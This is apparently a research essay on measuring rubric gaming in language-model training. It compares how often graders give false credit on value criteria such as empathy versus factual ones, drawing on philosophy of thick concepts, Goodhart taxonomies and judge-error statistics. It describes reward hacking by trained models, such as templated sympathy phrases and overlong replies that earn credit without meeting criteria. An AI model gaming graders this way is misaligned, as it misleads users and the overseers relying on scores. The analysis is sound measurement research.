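A simple test is whether the sympathetic sentence would fit equally well in a reply to another worried parent. "I'm so sorry to hear that" would, but "After your older son's seizure, it makes sense that you can't stop watching this one breathe" would not. Even modest optimization would make the test unreliable, because a model could learn a template that copies a detail from each message, but the test gives reference judges something to apply besides their impression of warmth.

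(Sincerity does matter if a model claims to have a life. "I felt the same when my own son was ill" is false, and a criterion about honesty should penalize it. It would be confusing to count it as gaming an empathy criterion.)

We don't need to show intention to count a reply as gaming either. In *Being kind in unkind spaces*, a first-year medical student called Blake recalls telling a friend "I'm really sorry" because a delivery app had no breakfast sandwich. He had no marks to gain and wasn't trying to deceive anybody, and he was dismayed to notice that the phrase had become a habit. A model that opens every reply with sympathy may be more like Blake than like a candidate calculating how to get a mark. Reward made the phrase more likely, which can happen without any plan to fool the grader.

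### Three rates from the same counts

Suppose that researchers have settled on counting false credits and have a reference judgment for every criterion. Let *F* be the number of false credits. They can divide it by all the criteria (*T*), by the criteria that the training grader credits (*C*), or by the criteria that the reference judgment marks as unmet (*U*):

$$\frac{F}{T}\qquad\qquad\frac{F}{C}\qquad\qquad\frac{F}{U}$$

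The unmet criteria are the false credits plus the correct denials, which are the cases where the grader and the reference judgment agree that the reply fails. The following invented example has 1,000 criteria of each kind.

| | Value criteria | Factual criteria |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria, *T* | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Credits from the training grader, *C* | 900 | 400 |
| False credits, *F* | 270 | 140 |
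| Denials from the training grader | 100 | 600 |
| Correct denials | 90 | 590 |
| Unmet criteria, *U* | 270 + 90 = 360 | 140 + 590 = 730 |
| **False credits among all criteria, *F/T*** | 27% | 14% |
| **False credits among credited criteria, *F/C*** | 30% | 35% |
| **False credits among unmet criteria, *F/U*** | 75% | 19% |

Value criteria appear to be gamed about twice as often as factual criteria when the rate is calculated over all criteria, and four times as often when it is calculated over unmet criteria. When it is calculated over credited criteria, factual criteria appear to be gamed slightly more often. All three calculations use the same verdicts.

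The reversal happens because the model succeeds at different rates on the two kinds of criteria. Among credited criteria, the rate is the product of two quantities:

$$\frac{F}{C}=\frac{F}{U}\times\frac{U}{C}$$

For value criteria, the grader accepts 75% of the failures, but there are only 360 failures for 900 credits (0.40 per credit), so the result is 0.75 × 0.40 = 30%. For factual criteria, the grader accepts only 19% of the failures, but the model fails much more often, with 730 failures for 400 credits (1.83 per credit), so the result is 0.19 × 1.83, or about 35%.

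The rates have different uses. If all criteria have equal weight, *F/T* is the amount that false credit adds to the average reward. *F/C* measures how far to distrust a credit, which matters to anyone relying on the scores. *F/U* is the chance that a failure earns credit, so it comes closest to showing whether one kind of criterion is easier to game than another.

The simplest form of the proposed measurement uses *F/C*, partly because it requires reference judgments only on the credited criteria. To calculate *F/U*, researchers also have to check the denials, which in this example means another 700 judgments.

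Real improvement also changes some of the rates. Suppose the model learns to state the correct dose in 300 cases where it used to fail and the grader rightly denied credit, while the 140 false credits remain. *C* rises from 400 to 700 and *U* falls from 730 to 430, so *F/C* falls from 35% to 20% and *F/U* rises from 19% to 33%. *F/T* stays at 14%. A reader who saw only one of these rates could conclude that gaming had fallen, risen or stayed the same, depending on which rate it was. Publishing all four counts (true credits, false credits, correct denials and wrong denials) for each kind of criterion is safest, because readers can then calculate any of the rates.

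Published names for these rates can mislead. In statistics, "false-positive rate" usually means *F/U*, but Mahmoud and colleagues use it for *F/T* when they compare possible training graders. Their table shows this because agreement, false positives and false negatives add up to 100%.

Yang and colleagues track an "overclaim fraction", the fraction of criteria that the training grader marks as satisfied and a stronger judge rejects. Their figures fit only *F/T*, though the description could also mean *F/C*. In one of their medical runs, the overclaim fraction was 41.5%. Based on the pass rates they report for the same replies, the falsely credited criteria made up 47% of the credited criteria (*F/C*) and 81% of the unmet ones (*F/U*). Comparing the 41.5% with an *F/U* from another paper would therefore be very misleading.

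### Counting only new credits

Mahmoud and colleagues' main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only the credits that a model has just gained. They saved the policy every 25 training iterations and graded each saved version, or checkpoint, on the same prompts. Let $A_t$ be the set of criteria, across all prompts, that the training grader credits at checkpoint *t* but did not credit at the checkpoint before. Let $B_t$ be the criteria in $A_t$ that all three models on the reference panel reject at checkpoint *t*. With $w_c$ as the weight of criterion *c*, the exploitation rate is

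$$E_t=\frac{\sum_{c\in B_t} w_c}{\sum_{c\in A_t} w_c}$$

This rate belongs to the same family as *F/C*, but both the top and the bottom of the fraction leave out older credits.

The rate counts only new credits because the policy had habits before the rubric training, and some of them already earn false credit. Leaving out the earlier credits is meant to isolate what training is teaching at that moment. Suppose that all weights are equal and that the grader credits 500 criteria at one checkpoint, 50 of them falsely. At the next checkpoint it credits the same 500 and 60 more, and the panel rejects 30 of the 60. The exploitation rate is 50%, but only 80 of the 560 total credits, or 14%, are false, so the overall share would hide how often the new credits are false.

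The restriction doesn't entirely exclude behavior the policy already had, because verdicts also change by chance. The policy writes a new reply at every checkpoint, and a grader may accept one vague sentence and reject the next. Suppose a policy has stopped changing and never meets a criterion, but the grader credits it half the time at random. The criterion will then count as newly credited at about one checkpoint in four (one half times one half), always falsely. Vague criteria probably produce more of these chance changes than precise ones. Partly for this reason, the change in the exploitation rate over training is more informative than its level.

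The rate is also based on few new credits when the grader already credits nearly everything at the start of training. In the invented example, the grader credits 900 of the 1,000 value criteria. A model that started training at that level and kept those credits could gain at most 100 more. A model that had opened every reply with stock sympathy from the beginning would have a low exploitation rate on "shows empathy", or none at all, because it had no new credits to gain.

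The rate is a conservative estimate because a credit counts as false only if all three models on the panel reject it. If the panel splits more often over whether a response "shows empathy" than over whether it gives the right dose, the rate will leave out more false credits on value criteria than on factual ones.

### Subtracting the untrained model's rate

To measure how much rubric training changed the gaming rate, researchers need to grade the model from before that training on the same prompts, with the same criteria, training grader and reference judges. They can then subtract the earlier rate from the later one for each kind of criterion.

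Subtracting the rate from before training can also reverse a ranking. In the invented example, the grader gave false credit to 75% of unmet value criteria and 19% of unmet factual criteria. Suppose the rates before training were 72% and 5%. Training then added 3 percentage points on value criteria and 14 on factual criteria. The grader is far more lenient about value criteria, but the model has learned to exploit it mainly on factual ones. Without the earlier rates, all of the 75% would look like gaming.

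Yang and colleagues make a similar argument about the gap between their two judges' scores. They don't interpret the size of the gap, because a judge with a fixed bias would produce a gap whatever the policy did. But a fixed bias can't explain why the stronger judge's score falls during training while the training grader's score keeps rising. They acknowledge that the argument fails if the stronger judge's errors change as the policy's style changes.

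Comparing increases in percentage points can also mislead, because a rate that starts at 72% can rise by at most 28 points, while one that starts at 5% can rise by 95. Researchers can avoid this by following the individual criteria that the untrained model failed and for which the grader rightly denied credit. After training, each of these is either truly met, still unmet without credit, or unmet with credit, and researchers can compare how often the last outcome occurs for each kind of criterion. However, if the grader is lenient, there will be few value criteria to follow, and those few will be the ones where stock phrases didn't earn credit.

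"Untrained" here means untrained on the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been tuned to follow instructions. If earlier training had taught the model to open with "I'm so sorry to hear that", the phrase would appear in the first measurement and the subtraction would remove it. The difference therefore measures how much gaming training on the rubrics added, which can be much less than what a user would find in the model's replies.

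## What each explanation predicts

A gaming rate can help settle the dispute only if the two explanations predict different rates. The argument that they do has three premises:

1. If value words resist being broken into descriptive checks, trained models will game value criteria more often than factual and format criteria.
2. If models game value criteria only because optimization exploits any imperfect measure, they will game every kind of criterion equally often.
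3. Researchers can measure the rates for different kinds of criteria in a comparable way.

A higher rate of gaming on value criteria does little to support the special-resistance reading unless the generic Goodhart reading predicts equal rates (premise 2). Equal rates do little to support the generic reading unless special resistance predicts a gap (premise 1).

Premise 3 depends on how lenient the training grader is and how far researchers can trust the reference judgments. Premises 1 and 2 are about what follows from each explanation, so researchers can test them before training a model.

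### The argument that value words have no descriptive pattern

The best-known philosophical support for premise 1 comes from John McDowell's *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). Most philosophers accept that two acts can't differ in kindness without also differing in some descriptive way, such as what somebody did or knew. McDowell denied that all kind acts must therefore share some descriptive feature. In a passage quoted in Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context*, he points out that however many kind acts we list, there may be no way to group just those acts without using "kind" or another value word. Simon Blackburn called this property shapelessness.

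Two examples that Väyrynen collects show why people find the idea plausible. Margaret Little observes that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but inflicting pain during a spinal tap need not be. In Simon Kirchin's example, refusing to share chocolate with a child may be cruel, but it can be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If somebody has just hurt her feelings, sharing may be kinder, and further details can keep changing the verdict. The fever example raised the same problem, because each new check left room for another cold reply to the mother.

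McDowell also argued that if kind acts had a descriptive pattern, an outsider who had never tried to understand why a community admires kindness could still learn to predict which new acts it would call kind. He thought this was impossible. In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) offers the explanation that the outsider can't detect a pattern because there isn't one.

If value terms are shapeless, every checklist for empathy will sometimes give the wrong answer. But the case for shapelessness is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature. McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against the idea. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is Kirchin's, that for all we know, value terms are shapeless.

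### The reply from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start with how descriptive information changes moral judgments. For example, someone hears that a person broke a promise and thinks the act was wrong. They change their mind when they learn that breaking it saved a life, then return to their first view when they learn that many more people died as a result.

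In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) sets out and criticizes Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument. It starts from the fact that people learn a word from a limited number of examples and can then apply it correctly to new cases. According to the argument, the best explanation is that the examples have something in common that learners pick up, and without it this ability would be a mystery.

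The common feature can be an untidy one. Wittgenstein's famous example is the word "game". Chess and tennis are both contests, and tennis and catch both use a ball, but no single feature seems to unite all games. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that every game might still have feature A or feature B or feature C. This either-or description would be a pattern, even though none of the three features appears in every game. (A list such as "chess or tennis or catch" wouldn't help, because it couldn't explain how anybody recognizes a new game.)

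According to Tsu, Jay Garfield objects that people could learn such a pattern only if it were short and clear, and that if it were, somebody should have written it down. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that people follow patterns they can't put into words. Tsu replies that the three philosophers still need to explain how people do this.

Neural networks partly weaken this objection. An image classifier can learn to tell cats from dogs though nobody can write out the rule it follows, so a finite learner can pick up a pattern that nobody can state. This doesn't prove that kindness has a pattern, or that a network would follow the same pattern as people in unfamiliar cases.

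For rubric writers, though, it matters little who is right. Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, the pattern for "empathetic" might still take thousands of clauses to write out. Väyrynen notes that shapelessness is a claim about what is possible in principle, so a pattern that is merely too complex for language or thought isn't evidence for it. But rubric writers can't use a pattern that nobody can write down, and any shorter checklist will fail to match it fully.

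Even if McDowell is right, a short checklist might work well enough. Shapelessness concerns every actual and possible case, whereas a rubric for the fever question only has to sort the replies a model might write to one mother. Four good checks could do this even if a philosopher could invent a reply that defeats them. How often a model finds such a reply depends on how heavily it is trained against the checks, which can't be determined from the philosophical argument.

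### Whether the problem is specific to values

Premise 1 is also true only if the problem is worse for value words than for other words. Väyrynen argues that philosophers have given no reason to think it is. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of "horse" or "red" in independent terms, and it seems impossible to say which experiences are painful without relying on an understanding of "painful". He thinks the examples of cruelty and kindness show at most that we can't replace those words with others, which is also true of many words that don't evaluate anything.

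McDowell's argument extends beyond values. He drew on Wittgenstein's discussion of rules and, as Väyrynen notes, applied it to continuing an arithmetical series. He held that nobody can grasp the rule for the series independently of the inclinations they acquired in learning it. If this reasoning shows that "empathetic" is hard to check, it also applies to the multiplication that gives a 16 kg child a dose of 240 mg.

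Suppose the fever rubric also included the criterion "suggests a game the child can play in bed". This criterion is descriptive, and careful readers would rarely disagree about whether a reply meets it, but "game" is the standard example of a word without a neat definition. If a missing definition is enough to make a criterion easy to game, models should game this one about as often as "shows empathy". I expect a grader would handle it easily. If so, the missing definition can't be what makes empathy hard to grade.

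Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, accept much of McDowell's argument, including that nobody can work out from a description alone which acts are courageous or just. But unlike him, they think a thick word can still be analyzed into a description and thin evaluations such as "good", and they propose two ways to do this.

The first uses a description that narrows the options without settling on one. To call a distribution just is to say, roughly, that it is good because of some unspecified features of how it shares things out. One person may think the relevant feature is equality, and another that it is reward in proportion to merit, so they can use the same word and disagree about which distributions are just.

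The second includes another evaluation in the description. Integrity involves sticking to a good goal despite temptation, so to apply the word we have to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. Elstein and Hurka give the example of a man who keeps building his beer-mat collection while Nazism rises around him. He is persistent, but few people would say he has integrity.

An analysis of "empathetic" along these lines might be that a reply is good because of some unspecified features of how it responds to the other person's feelings. A rubric writer can't turn this into a checklist without deciding which features those are. But the analysis suggests that the difficulty may come from the word "good". If so, "gives a good answer" should be at least as easy to game as "shows empathy", because it contains the same kind of evaluation with even less description to guide the grader. A comparison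 can test this prediction only if it includes thin criteria like "gives a good answer".

### A grader that learned the word from use

The argument about checklists seems to assume that the training grader has one. But a language model learned "empathy" from its use in a huge amount of text, much as people learn words from hearing others use them. Even if the word is shapeless, meaning that no descriptive checklist captures it, something trained on examples could still apply it well.

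Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect the grader to have learned at least part of the pattern people follow. Its mistakes would then come from incomplete learning, as they could with any word, and better training data should reduce them.

On McDowell's view, a grader could apply "empathetic" to new cases as well as a person could if it has, in some sense, learned the concern behind the word. If it has learned only the surface features that usually accompany the word, it should do well on familiar cases and poorly on unusual ones. That weakness would matter a great deal in rubric training, because optimization can produce replies unlike anything people normally write. A grader that connects empathy with sympathetic phrases may judge ordinary letters correctly but give credit to a reply that repeats the phrases and ignores the mother.

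Premise 1 therefore needs the further assumption that the grader is worse at recognizing empathy than at recognizing a dose in the replies that training produces. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the grader's accuracy, and a supporter of the generic reading can accept it too.

The premise has another problem when the rubric splits its criteria into smaller checks. A cold reply can meet every check, so none of them gives it false credit. The special-resistance reading could therefore be entirely right while the gaming rate on the checks stayed low. Whether finer criteria lower the rate is a separate question for an experiment.

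### Four Goodhart effects

Premise 2 is that generic pressure produces equal rates. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimization can make a measure diverge from its goal. All four can occur even if values pose no special difficulty, and none implies that every measure fails to the same degree.

The simplest explanation is regressional Goodhart. An imperfect measure combines the goal with error, so choosing the highest scores also favors cases where the error is high. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate probably won't be the best player. Rubric training reinforces replies that the grader overrates just as it reinforces replies that deserve their scores.

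Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* describes it as ordinary error from an imperfect correlation, and suggests reserving the name "Goodhart's law" for failures that people didn't expect.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches cases where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge might be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds beyond its design limit. A grader could likewise work well on ordinary medical replies but fail on one like the 10,900-character answer to "My baby has a fever".

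Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody changes a measure without changing what it was supposed to indicate. Raising a student's grade, for example, doesn't teach the student anything. In ordinary conversation, "I'm so sorry to hear that" is some evidence that the speaker was listening. It stops being evidence once a model learns to put it at the start of every reply.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In the usual example, British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Rewarding a model for rubric points looks similar, although the model can learn to exploit the reward without having goals like the breeders'.

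Manheim and Garrabrant claim that all inexact measures diverge from their goals at the extremes. Premise 2 depends on the much stronger claim that they diverge by the same amount. A check for "240 mg" and a judgment about empathy can both go wrong, but there is no reason to expect them to go wrong equally often.

### How error affects the amount of gaming

A simple selection model shows how large the difference can be. Let *V* be how well a reply really does what a criterion asks, and let *U* be the grader's impression of it:

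$$U=V+\text{error}$$

Suppose that *V* and the error are independent, follow normal distributions and have an average of zero. If the grader gives a reply the score *u*, its expected real quality is

$$E[V\mid U=u]=u\cdot\frac{\operatorname{var}(V)}{\operatorname{var}(V)+\operatorname{var}(\text{error})}$$

This is a special case of a formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real quality. When the grader makes large errors, the fraction is small, and a high score is weaker evidence that the reply is good.

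If the variance of *V* is 1 and a reply scores 3, an error variance of 0.1 gives an expected quality of 3/1.1, or about 2.73, which is 0.27 below the score. An error variance of 1 gives an expected quality of 3/2 = 1.5, which is 1.5 below the score. The shortfall is more than five times as large for the noisier score, although the formula has no term for what the criterion is about.

This comparison understates the difference because noisy scores are more spread out, which makes a score of 3 easier to reach. If training instead favors replies that score three standard deviations above average under each grader, the shortfalls are 0.29 and 2.12.

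Rubric verdicts are "met" or "not met", so getting a gaming rate from the model takes one more step. Suppose a reply really meets the criterion when *V* is above 1, and the grader gives credit when *U* is above 1. The table shows the results for an untrained model and for one trained to repeat only the kinds of replies that already earned credit.

| | Error variance 0.1 | Error variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
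| False credits among credited criteria (*F/C*), before and after | 21% | 55% |
| False credits among all criteria (*F/T*), before | 4% | 13% |
| False credits among all criteria (*F/T*), after | 21% | 55% |

*F/C* stays the same because the model chooses credited replies more often, but the mix of good and bad replies among them doesn't change. *F/T* rises because the model now earns credit every time. A researcher who subtracts the untrained model's rate would therefore find no gaming with *F/C*, but with *F/T* would find considerably more gaming on the noisier criterion than on the other. In this model, *F/C* would rise only if something besides selection changed, such as the model producing new kinds of replies that the grader misjudges.

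The simple model's formula implies that real quality should keep rising, if slowly, as the grader's score rises. In real training, Gao and colleagues found that quality rose at first and then fell. They concluded that either the errors break the model's assumptions or another Goodhart effect is involved.

The shape of the error distribution matters as well as its variance. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors follow a normal distribution. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases. Two criteria with the same average grader error could therefore lead to very different results if one criterion's grader makes many small mistakes and the other's occasionally makes a huge one.

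The experiment by Gao and colleagues also shows that gaming doesn't require a goal that is hard to describe. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers replaced human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimized GPT-3 series language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

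In this setup, the goal is whatever the gold model computes. That goal has an exact pattern, even though nobody could write it out in a sentence, and the proxies could still be overoptimized. Training the proxies on more data improved results and reduced overoptimization. An imperfectly learned measure was enough to cause the problem. The experiment doesn't show whether a goal like empathy would make overoptimization worse, because the researchers had no descriptive goal for comparison.

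### The reply that the noise is the resistance

A supporter of special resistance can accept the selection model and still object to how I have used it. They might ask why the grader makes larger errors on empathy. If it does so because no description captures empathy, then special resistance causes gaming through those larger errors, so the errors aren't an alternative explanation.

I think this is a good reply, but making it means giving up the original test. Both sides now agree that models will game value criteria more often if graders judge those criteria less accurately. The gaming rate doesn't show why the graders are less accurate. It could be because the criteria are evaluative, because their wording is vague, because the training data contained few good examples, or because the grader is a cheap model.

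The remaining dispute is whether the extra error can be removed. Under the generic reading, errors on value criteria could fall as low as errors on doses if developers keep improving their graders, and the gap in gaming should then disappear. If value criteria are specially resistant, the improvement should stop earlier, leaving some error that better models and more examples can't remove. Researchers could study much of this without training a policy, by testing graders on a fixed set of difficult replies.

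Even a lasting difference would need careful interpretation. If competent readers disagree about whether a reply is empathetic, some of the grader's apparent errors may be cases with no single correct verdict. The same could happen with the criterion "gives a fairly detailed history", which is vague but not evaluative.

### How much each result should count

The comparison can have three results, and each explanation can accommodate all of them with enough additional assumptions.

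| Result | Special-resistance reading | Generic Goodhart reading |
|---|---|---|
| Value criteria have a higher rate | The expected result | Graders make larger errors on the value criteria |
| The rates are equal | The resistance is small, or decomposed criteria hide it | Graders are about equally fallible on both kinds |
| Value criteria have a lower rate | Some other problem with the factual criteria outweighs the resistance | Graders make larger errors on the factual criteria |

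The third result is plausible. A model might learn to write replies that really are empathetic, while a grader with little medical knowledge keeps accepting wrong doses. The rates could also be equal because training was too short to produce much gaming and both are close to zero, which would be almost no evidence for or against either explanation.

No result rules out either reading, so a result is useful to the extent that it is more likely under one reading than under the other. Setting aside the third result for now, we can suppose, for illustration, that a higher rate on value criteria has a probability of 0.9 under special resistance and 0.6 under the generic reading. We set the second number fairly high because value criteria in ordinary rubrics are often vague, but no higher, because graders can struggle with medical facts too.

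The probability of a gap is 0.9 under special resistance and 0.6 under the generic reading, so a gap would favor special resistance by 1.5 to 1. The probabilities of equal rates are 0.1 and 0.4, so equal rates would favor the generic reading by 4 to 1. Someone who first thought the two readings equally likely should give special resistance a probability of 60% if the gap appears and 20% if the rates are equal.

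At least with these numbers, equal rates are therefore more informative than a gap. A gap should appear fairly often even if there is no special resistance, though people hoping to demonstrate that resistance would probably find a gap the most exciting result.

The 0.6 matters most here. Someone who accepts premise 2 would replace 0.6 with a number close to zero, since they think generic pressure produces equal rates. With 0.05, a gap would favor special resistance by 18 to 1. Almost all of the original argument's apparent strength comes from the assumption of equal rates, and the selection model gives us good reason to reject it.

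Including the third result changes the numbers slightly. Suppose equal rates have a probability of 0.09 under special resistance and 0.3 under the generic reading, while a lower rate on value criteria has a probability of 0.01 under special resistance and 0.1 under the generic reading. Equal rates then favor the generic reading by about 3.3 to 1, and a lower rate favors it by 10 to 1.

Repeating the same experiment may not help much. Five independent results that each favored special resistance by 1.5 to 1 would together favor it by about 7.6 to 1. But if all five experiments used vague value criteria and precise factual ones, the same difference in wording could explain every gap, and the last four results would add very little to the first.

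A better approach is to make a gap less likely under the generic reading by choosing value and factual criteria on which the grader was equally accurate before training. If a gap then had a probability of 0.5 under special resistance and 0.1 under the generic reading, finding one would favor special resistance by 5 to 1. This works only if special resistance means more than a larger initial grading error. Supporters of special resistance who think it is only that error would have no reason to expect a gap after the matching, so they would need to show that better graders can't eliminate the error.

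## Lenient graders and uncertain reference judgments

In the selection model, a grader's errors averaged out to zero. Real graders can be consistently too lenient or too strict, and if they are more lenient about empathy than about doses, that difference is enough to produce a gap between the gaming rates. Mistakes in the reference judgments can also produce or hide a gap.

### A gap without any training

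Suppose a grader marks replies from a model that hasn't yet trained on rubrics, and credits 80% of value criteria and 80% of factual criteria. When a reply meets a criterion of either kind, the grader gives credit 95% of the time (its sensitivity). When a reply fails a criterion, the grader wrongly gives credit 5% of the time for factual criteria and 40% of the time for value criteria (specificities of 95% and 60%).

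The number of false credits depends on how many criteria the replies truly meet. Let $\theta$ be that share, *p* the share that the grader credits, *s* its sensitivity and *d* its specificity. Credits come from met criteria that the grader recognizes and from failures that it accepts:

$$p=\theta s+(1-\theta)(1-d)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+d-1}{s+d-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is when the test for it makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to verdicts from language models. In the example, $\theta$ is 0.40/0.55, or about 73%, for value criteria and 0.75/0.90, or about 83%, for factual criteria.

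| Per 1,000 criteria | Value criteria | Factual criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Credits from the grader | 800 | 800 |
| Truly met | 727 | 833 |
| Truly met and credited | 691 | 792 |
| Unmet | 273 | 167 |
| False credits | 109 | 8 |
| **False credits among credited criteria, *F/C*** | 14% | 1% |

Value criteria appear to be gamed 13 times as often as factual and format criteria, even though the model hasn't learned to exploit anything. This is partly because these replies fail more value criteria. But if they truly met 80% of both kinds, the apparent gaming rates would still be about 10% for value criteria and 1% for factual and format criteria.

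This can't be seen from the grader's totals. Its figure of 80% is 7 percentage points above the model's true success rate on value criteria and 3 points below it on factual criteria. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge tends to overrate models whose true success rate is below a certain point and underrate those above it, and that this point depends on the judge's two error rates. For this grader, the point is 89% for value criteria and 50% for factual criteria.

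Researchers have to estimate *s* and *d* from criteria that people have checked, and small samples make the correction imprecise. If they measured the 60% on 100 unmet value criteria, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%, which would put the gaming rate between 21% and 9%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example of how to report this uncertainty. It measured a judge's sensitivity on 70 pairs of review comments and specificity on 94, then repeated the correction 10,000 times, randomly varying both figures.

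The correction can also fail. If the grader credited only 30% of the value criteria, the formula would imply that −18% of them were met, which would suggest that the error rates came from a different sort of reply. The formula can't recover defects from a count of zero either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no defects in a batch of conversations from a deployed agent, although human reviewers confirmed 23.

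### How reference judges create gaming or hide it

Using the table requires knowing which criteria the replies truly meet. In practice, researchers have reference judgments, and physicians disagree in 22.5% of HealthBench cases. Nearly all of those cases had exactly two physicians. If each case had one right answer and the physicians made independent mistakes at the same rate *e*, then 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.225, so *e* would be about 13%. A single physician checking 1,000 deserved credits would then reject about 130 of them, and researchers would report a gaming rate of about 13% for a model that never games criteria.

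Requiring three physicians to reject a credit unanimously would cut those 130 wrong rejections to about two. Mahmoud and colleagues use the same rule with a panel of model judges. But requiring unanimity also lets some real gaming through, and more of it when individual judges are less reliable. Three independent judges who each catch 70% of failures will all catch the same failure only 34% of the time (0.7³). If each catches 95%, all three will catch it 86% of the time.

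Suppose the training grader gives 1,000 credits on value criteria and 1,000 on factual criteria, and 300 of each are false, so the true gaming rate is 30% for both. Each reference judge catches 70% of the false credits on value criteria and 95% on factual criteria, and wrongly rejects 10% of the deserved credits of either kind. The measured gaming rate depends on the rule for combining the judges' verdicts.

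| A credit counts as false if | Value criteria | Factual criteria |
|---|---|---|
| at least one of the three judges rejects it | 48% | 49% |
| at least two reject it | 25% | 32% |
| all three reject it | 10% | 26% |

With the unanimous rule, factual criteria appear to be gamed two and a half times as often as value criteria. Counting a credit as gamed if any judge rejects it nearly removes the difference but makes both rates far too high.

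These figures assume that the judges err independently, which language models rarely do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine model judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas with independent errors this would be expected on fewer than one. Asking the same model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes from Qwen3 models had a correlation of at least 0.94 on one benchmark.

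Requiring unanimity has less effect when the judges' errors are correlated. If three judges always made the same mistakes, they would unanimously catch 70% of the failures instead of 34%, but no rule in the table would catch the other 30%.

The reference judges may also share the training grader's leniency. In the first example, the grader gave 109 false credits on value criteria. Judges who accept the same failures as the grader would find none of them, so the measured rate would be 0% for value criteria and about 1% for factual ones. Judges who are equally lenient but make their mistakes independently of the grader would each find about 65, so the measured rate for value criteria would be 8% instead of 14%.

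Using stronger models as graders doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 84 of the most confident errors by Jev, a model that selects answers to rubric questions without writing text. Three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies did so in 94.8% of their verdicts. All 84 items came from rating scales, but the paper also found this tendency on HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria.

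### What graders get wrong, by kind of criterion

The worked examples need real rates in place of 60% and 95%, but published figures for "leniency" don't all measure the same thing. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) defines it as the share of a judge's errors that are too generous. The grader in the first example accepts 40% of failures on value criteria and 5% on factual criteria, but by this definition its leniency is 75% and 17%. A judge that made only two errors in 1,000 verdicts, both too generous, would have a leniency of 100%.

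Correlations have a different weakness. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, points out that a judge can correlate highly with human graders even if it is always too strict by the same amount. The same is true of a judge that is always too generous.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* compares kinds of criteria most clearly, though it uses correlations. Three people and five language models rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The researchers compared each model with individual people because an average across raters is less noisy and would make the models look better.

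| Rubric | Correlation between people | Correlation between models and people | Models as a share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality (verifiable constraints) | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |

The researchers call the last two rubrics subjective, but one of them concerns hallucinations, which are false or invented claims, so it is mainly about facts. That rubric is hard to check, as is "contains no medically incorrect statements". The result therefore supports a difference between criteria that are easy and hard to verify, not between facts and values. It also relies on a single verifiable rubric.

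Other studies find low agreement on criteria about form. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), language models and 12 people judged 24 explanations of software failures. They agreed in 74% to 88% of cases on whether an explanation identified the cause or helped with a fix, but in only about 58% on whether it was brief enough. The models judged more explanations brief enough than the people did. In one evaluation in *Autorubric*, a model judge recognized 70% of the replies that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too long. If training graders have the same weakness, it could help explain answers like the 10,900-character reply about a baby's fever.

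The same evaluation in *Autorubric* found 87% accuracy on the factual criterion, which had only two possible answers, and 38% to 58% on criteria with ordered scales. This difference in answer types weakens the results as evidence of a gap between facts and judgments. On the scales, 85% to 93% of verdicts were within one step of the correct one. *Autorubric* warns that these data can't separate the effect of the answer type from that of the criterion's subject.

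*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* includes two sets of yes-or-no criteria. One is about whether chemistry answers contain specific points, and the other uses HealthBench's consensus criteria, many of which are about conduct such as hedging. The three language models judged 76% to 79% of the chemistry criteria correctly and 70% to 80% of the HealthBench ones. One model accounts for most of the wider range on HealthBench, where disagreements among physicians limit how high any judge can score.

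The study also found that model judges can be harsher than people. On six of seven sets of ordered ratings, all three models gave lower marks than people did. When rating learners' essays, people chose the top two of five levels 36.3% of the time, and no model chose them more than 4.2% of the time. The researchers suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. A judge that avoids the top of a scale could still be lenient when the only choices are "met" and "not met".

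When language models judge medical safety, their errors lean toward leniency. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compares four language models' judgments of 50 responses with clinicians' judgments. GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once, and even the most balanced model was too lenient 10 times and too strict 4 times. Judging whether a response to an incomplete question is "appropriate" requires both values and medical knowledge, so this study can't separate the two.

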